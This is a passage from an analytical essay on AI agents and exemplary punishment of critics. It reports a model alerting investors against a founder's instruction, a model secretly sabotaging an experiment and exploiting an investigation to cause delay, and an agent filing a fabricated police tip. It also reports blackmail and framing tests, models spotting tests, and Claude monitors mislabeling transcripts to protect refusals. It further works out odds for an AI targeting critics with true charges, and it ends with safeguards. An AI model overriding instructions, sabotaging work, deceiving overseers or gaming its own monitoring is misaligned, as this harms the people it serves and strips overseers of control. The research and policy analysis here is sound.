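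Two of their other simulations are relevant to choosing grounds for punishment and using an investigation. In one, GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a start-up founder who was hiding a payment to himself from investors. In some runs it helped him. In another run it told a lawyer what it had found, then warned the investors even though the founder had told it to stop. The accusation was true in the story, but the model made it without permission.

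In the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled a training experiment that it objected to. When a researcher caught it, the model reasoned that confessing might start a "massive investigation" and so delay the experiment. It was treating an investigation as a way to cause delay, although the model itself would have been the suspect.

### What a fictional test can show

Anthropic's newer models do much better on the 2025 tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its average rate of misbehaviour in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for crimes. The framing scenario is the closest of the three to having someone punished on false grounds.

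| Training added | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI not giving in to similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Conversations advising users about their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Roughly tripling the data with ethical reasons also lowered the rate to about 1%, but the advice conversations did this with about one twenty-eighth as much data. They also differed much more from the test, so their effect is more likely to carry over to new situations. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with methods of this kind, scored 0% on the three scenarios.

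A low score can also mean a model has learned to pass a particular test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful actions in situations their tests don't cover. Those actions could include turning a regulator on a critic.

Models often suspect that a scenario is a test, which makes the results harder to interpret. Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on these scenarios because the model so often said it might be in a test, according to a passage from the company's safety report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 30% of the rest. Researchers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 3%, although the model would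 misbehave 30% of the time if it believed every situation was real.

There is some evidence of this bias. In the 2025 tests, Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real. When researchers later suppressed the internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

But tests could also exaggerate the danger. Kutasov and colleagues think older Claude models treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. They might behave differently in an ordinary office. In 12 of 20 runs of the sabotage test, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so voicing suspicion made little visible difference. The fictional tests are good evidence that models can think of such plans and will sometimes carry them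 out, but a poor guide to how often they would do so in real life.

### Agents that contacted real institutions

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic agent sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026) reports that the agent was running an automated test on randomly selected websites. Spam filters caught the tip before it reached an investigator. An Anthropic agent also sent the US State Department 20 incomplete visa applications, which the department did not process.

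The false tip seems to have been an accident, and there is no sign that the agent was trying to harm a particular person. An agent can evidently submit a false accusation to the police without anyone asking it to, though an ordinary spam filter stopped this one. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September and told the police on 7 October. If a detective had believed it, an innocent person could have been under suspicion for more than two months before the company noticed.

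*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X for other real incidents. It found 698 between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI seemed to be pursuing an unintended aim, hiding something, or both. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing the subject rose only 1.7-fold. The incidents included lying to users and ignoring direct instructions, but none was catastrophic. People are more likely to post a shocking transcript than a dull one, and they can fake screenshots, so the count doesn't measure how common such behaviour is.

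AI agents have also taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations during tests. KRDO reports that this happened in 10 runs when a British institute gave models internet access while running 122 cybersecurity challenges, though there was no evidence that it had harmed anyone.

### Has anyone tested the whole plan?

No published study appears to test all six steps together. The nearest cases each leave out several:

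| Case | Aim under threat | Person targeted for opposing it | What the institution did | Effect on onlookers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail tests, 2025 | Staying in operation | Yes | None involved | Not tested |
| Coaching test, 2026 | Correcting a safety claim | No | Other labs' researchers asked for a new test | Not tested |
| MJ Rathbun | Getting its code accepted | Yes | None involved | No sign of deterrence |
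| Philadelphia tip | None known | No | Filtered out the tip | None known |

The effect on onlookers would be the hardest part to test. Researchers can build a fictional parliament and see whom a model would accuse, but AI-simulated legislators can't show how real ones would react to a colleague's disgrace. Researchers would have to study real cases of punishment to learn that, as Pan and Siegel did when they studied the followers of jailed Saudis.

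### Alone, with a patron, or as a tool

An AI acting alone would have trouble getting an institution to punish anyone. A civil court needs a plaintiff with a legal grievance, and a prosecutor usually wants a witness to question. An anonymous tip can start an inquiry, but police who receive many of them have little time for each.

A human patron could supply a name, money and legal standing. The patron might dislike the same bill, have a separate grudge against its sponsor, or believe the evidence, and need not know that the AI has a plan. But patrons can change their minds, keep the messages they received and testify about them.

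People can also use AI to punish their critics, with no misaligned system involved. OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese police who had ChatGPT polish reports on a campaign against dissidents. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a much larger abuse of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate, and that AI systems might replace these soldiers and officials. They see three main dangers. Leaders could staff the government or army with AI systems loyal only to them, someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others trust, or a small group could gain exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

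Their paper is about seizing power, but its argument also applies to exemplary punishment. The ruler with one prison cell had to rely on a public list because he could not punish everyone. If loyal AI investigators searched every critic's records, and he had enough courts and cells, he could threaten each critic separately and would have less need to make an example of anyone.

For now, people who use AI against their critics seem a greater danger than an AI acting alone. They already have the motives, and courts and police will listen to them.

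### Patience and true charges

An AI's main advantage would be finding offences with little human labour. A lawyer might need a week to search one legislator's records, while an AI could search the records of everyone who supports a bill. If 50 people publicly support it and each independently has a 10% chance of having broken some minor rule, the chance that at least one of them has done so is 99.5% (1 − 0.9^50). The charge would be true, so no one could expose it as a forgery.

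The chance that the bill's main sponsor has broken a rule is still only 10%. The AI might find a true charge against an obscure supporter whose punishment would frighten few people.

An AI could also keep trying for longer than most people. If each attempt had a 1.6% chance of success and failures had no consequences, the chance of at least one success would be 3% after two attempts and 79% after a hundred.

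Onlookers might be deterred without suspecting an AI. Some legislators and campaigners, including Alex Bores after the industry's campaign against him, already believe that AI companies punish critics. If several sponsors of AI bills got into legal trouble, their colleagues might blame the industry and become cautious. But a company that was wrongly blamed would have a strong reason to find out who was responsible.

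### Slow institutions and the cost of exposure

An AI could not control how fast an institution acts. Delay helped whoever wanted the Bhima Koregaon activists in prison, but an AI trying to stop a vote next month would gain little from an inquiry that starts next year.

Due process also lets defendants ask where the evidence came from and hire experts to examine it, as Rona Wilson's lawyers did. Even a true charge that holds up in court may lead investigators to the source of the tip.

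The AI would face the same deniability problem as a human punisher. Suppose each attempt has a 1.6% chance of success and a 2% chance of exposing the AI, and that exposure ends the campaign. Even with unlimited attempts, the AI would succeed before being exposed only 44% of the time (1.6/3.6).

Exposure would probably hurt an AI more than it hurts a ruler. Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House seven years after Jamal Khashoggi's murder, partly because other governments still needed Saudi Arabia. But a developer can withdraw a model within hours. Agents running on private computers are harder to stop because, as Shambaugh points out, no central authority can switch them all off.

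Exposure could also unite people who had disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI. In July 2026 Anthropic revealed that Claude models had hacked three organisations. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) called for congressional hearings, a full investigation and federal rules. Those incidents did not involve punishing critics. If legislators learned that an AI had ruined one of their colleagues, they would have a more personal reason to act, and few people would think the punishment was just. Punishment is most likely to backfire under these conditions.

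These objections are strong against an AI that acts alone and needs quick results, but weaker against a human patron who can wait, has a plausible grievance and would have complained anyway.

### Safeguards against any accuser

An institution that receives an accusation often can't tell whether it came from an honest witness, a rival or an AI. It can still look for independent evidence before it suspends or publicly names anyone. Whistleblowers often have good reason to hide their names, so banning anonymous tips would go too far. An agency could instead confirm that a complainant is a real person and keep the name from the accused.

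Checking the evidence does not protect a critic from a true but selective charge. Before prosecuting a prominent critic for a minor offence, prosecutors could record how they had treated others who did the same thing and let a judge see the comparison. This would protect the critic whoever sent the tip. It might also let some guilty people escape a penalty they deserve.

Legal defence funds would help critics survive an accusation. Colleagues can also promise to continue a target's work, as journalists did after Daphne Caruana Galizia's murder.

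Other safeguards concern the agents themselves. Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents, make their operators liable and require platforms to enforce both. Stan (2026) reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law currently has no clear answer. Brinsa (2026) describes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* how Andrew Ferguson, head of the US Federal Trade Commission, refused to treat agents as independent actors. Operators who expected to pay for an agent's false accusations would be less likely to tell it to respond without asking them first.

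Developers could also require a named human to approve any accusation before an agent sends it to police, regulators or journalists. In their published rules, OpenAI already tells its models not to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", and Anthropic tells Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action alone. Some real fraud would go unreported as a result. But a person who read the model's findings could still report it, and would then be accountable for the accusation.

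AI monitors can check more messages than people, but they may be biased towards the model they are checking. Lynch and colleagues asked five Claude models to label transcripts in which another Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The researchers told the models that developers would use the correct label to train away such refusals. The five models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases. A stricter definition cut this to between 7% and 23%, partly because some models declined to give a label. Models from other companies made the mistake less often, though the researchers had chosen transcripts about issues that matter especially to Claude. Using monitors from more than one developer and having people review serious accusations would reduce the risk that one model's bias decides a case.

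Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits for secret loyalties and wider access to powerful AI, so that no small group controls it alone. Both measures would make it harder for officials or company leaders to turn AI against their critics.

When these safeguards fail, the accused most needs a quick correction. Anthropic told Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after discovering it. A law could require people, companies, campaign groups and police forces to tell the recipient within a day of learning that they or their software sent a false accusation.
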